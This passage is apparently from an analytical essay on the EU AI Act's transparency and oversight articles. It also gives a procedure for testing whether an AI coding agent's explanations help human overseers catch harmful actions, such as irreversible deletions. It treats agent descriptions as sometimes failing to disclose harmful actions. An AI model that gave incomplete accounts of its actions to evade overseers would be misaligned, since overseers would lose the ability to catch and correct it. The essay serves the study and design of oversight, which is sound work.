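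### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret the system's output" and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help to explain the output. Khanna and colleagues treat explaining everything as the policy the Act mandates for these systems, but the Act is less specific than that.

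Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither article requires every recommendation to come with its own explanation. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision if it is based on certain high-risk systems, it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But the organization that made the decision owes the explanation to the person affected, not to the overseer, and gives it after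 the decision.

The Act therefore seems to let an organization delay or redesign what overseers see, provided that they can still interpret the output. Reporting a measured disclosure rate would fit the purpose of Articles 13 and 14, since it would describe a limit of the system and warn overseers against relying on the system too much. Vicente and Matute point out that the legislation doesn't define adequate supervision, so complying with it doesn't show that overseers catch harmful actions. A coding agent that tidies up branches wouldn't normally count as high-risk in any case.

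### How an organization could test its own explanations

An organization can find out whether its explanations help by comparing the decisions of overseers who see them with those of overseers who don't.

1. **Set the payoffs.** Decide how many needless blocks would be as bad as one harmful approval, separately for ordinary edits and irreversible deletions. Estimate the share of harmful actions in each queue from past cases.

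2. **Measure the explanations.** Inspect a random sample of actions, including ones with clean explanations, and record how many harmful and safe actions raised a flag. This gives the disclosure rate and the false-alarm rate.

3. **Ask overseers what they believe.** For example, ask how many of 100 harmful actions the agent's descriptions would reveal. Answers above the break-even rate are a warning sign if the measured rate is below it.

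4. **Assign prompts at random.** One group of overseers sees the action without an explanation and another sees the usual explanation. Further groups could see the explanation with its measured disclosure rate, or the underlying evidence. All groups should judge the same actions, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison.

5. **Count safe and harmful approvals separately.** If the explanation raises the approval rate by *R* for safe actions and *W* for harmful ones, the earlier formula, (1 − *p*)*R* − *pLW*, gives the change in payoff per action. Subtract the cost of any extra reading time.

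Suppose explanations raise approvals of safe actions from 80% to 88% and approvals of harmful actions from 30% to 34%. They raise the payoff per action by 0.058 in the routine queue and lower it by 0.008 in the risky queue. The organization should show explanations in the routine queue. In the risky queue, the difference is too small to matter, and the organization could try another format.

If overseers approve about 30% of harmful actions, estimating *W* to within five percentage points takes about 650 decisions on harmful actions in each group, and more if some overseers are much more careful than others. In the risky queue, five points of *W* are worth 0.09 per action, so a small trial could easily miss an effect that matters.

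Filling the test with harmful actions would supply those decisions quickly, but it would also put people on their guard. That may be why people caught far more in the permission experiment, where many actions overreached, than in Anthropic's test. Hiding harmless imitations of dangerous commands among ordinary ones, as Anthropic did, would be more realistic. If one prompt in twenty were an imitation, each group would need 13,000 prompts to see 650 imitations. Thirteen programmers who each see 50 prompts a day would reach that number in 20 working days.

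If the organization uses the results to choose a selective policy, it should test that policy on overseers whose decisions were not used to choose it. After a policy goes live, the organization can keep a small random group on the old prompt. Comparing this group with the rest after each update to the agent would show whether the explanations still help, even if the disclosure rate has changed.
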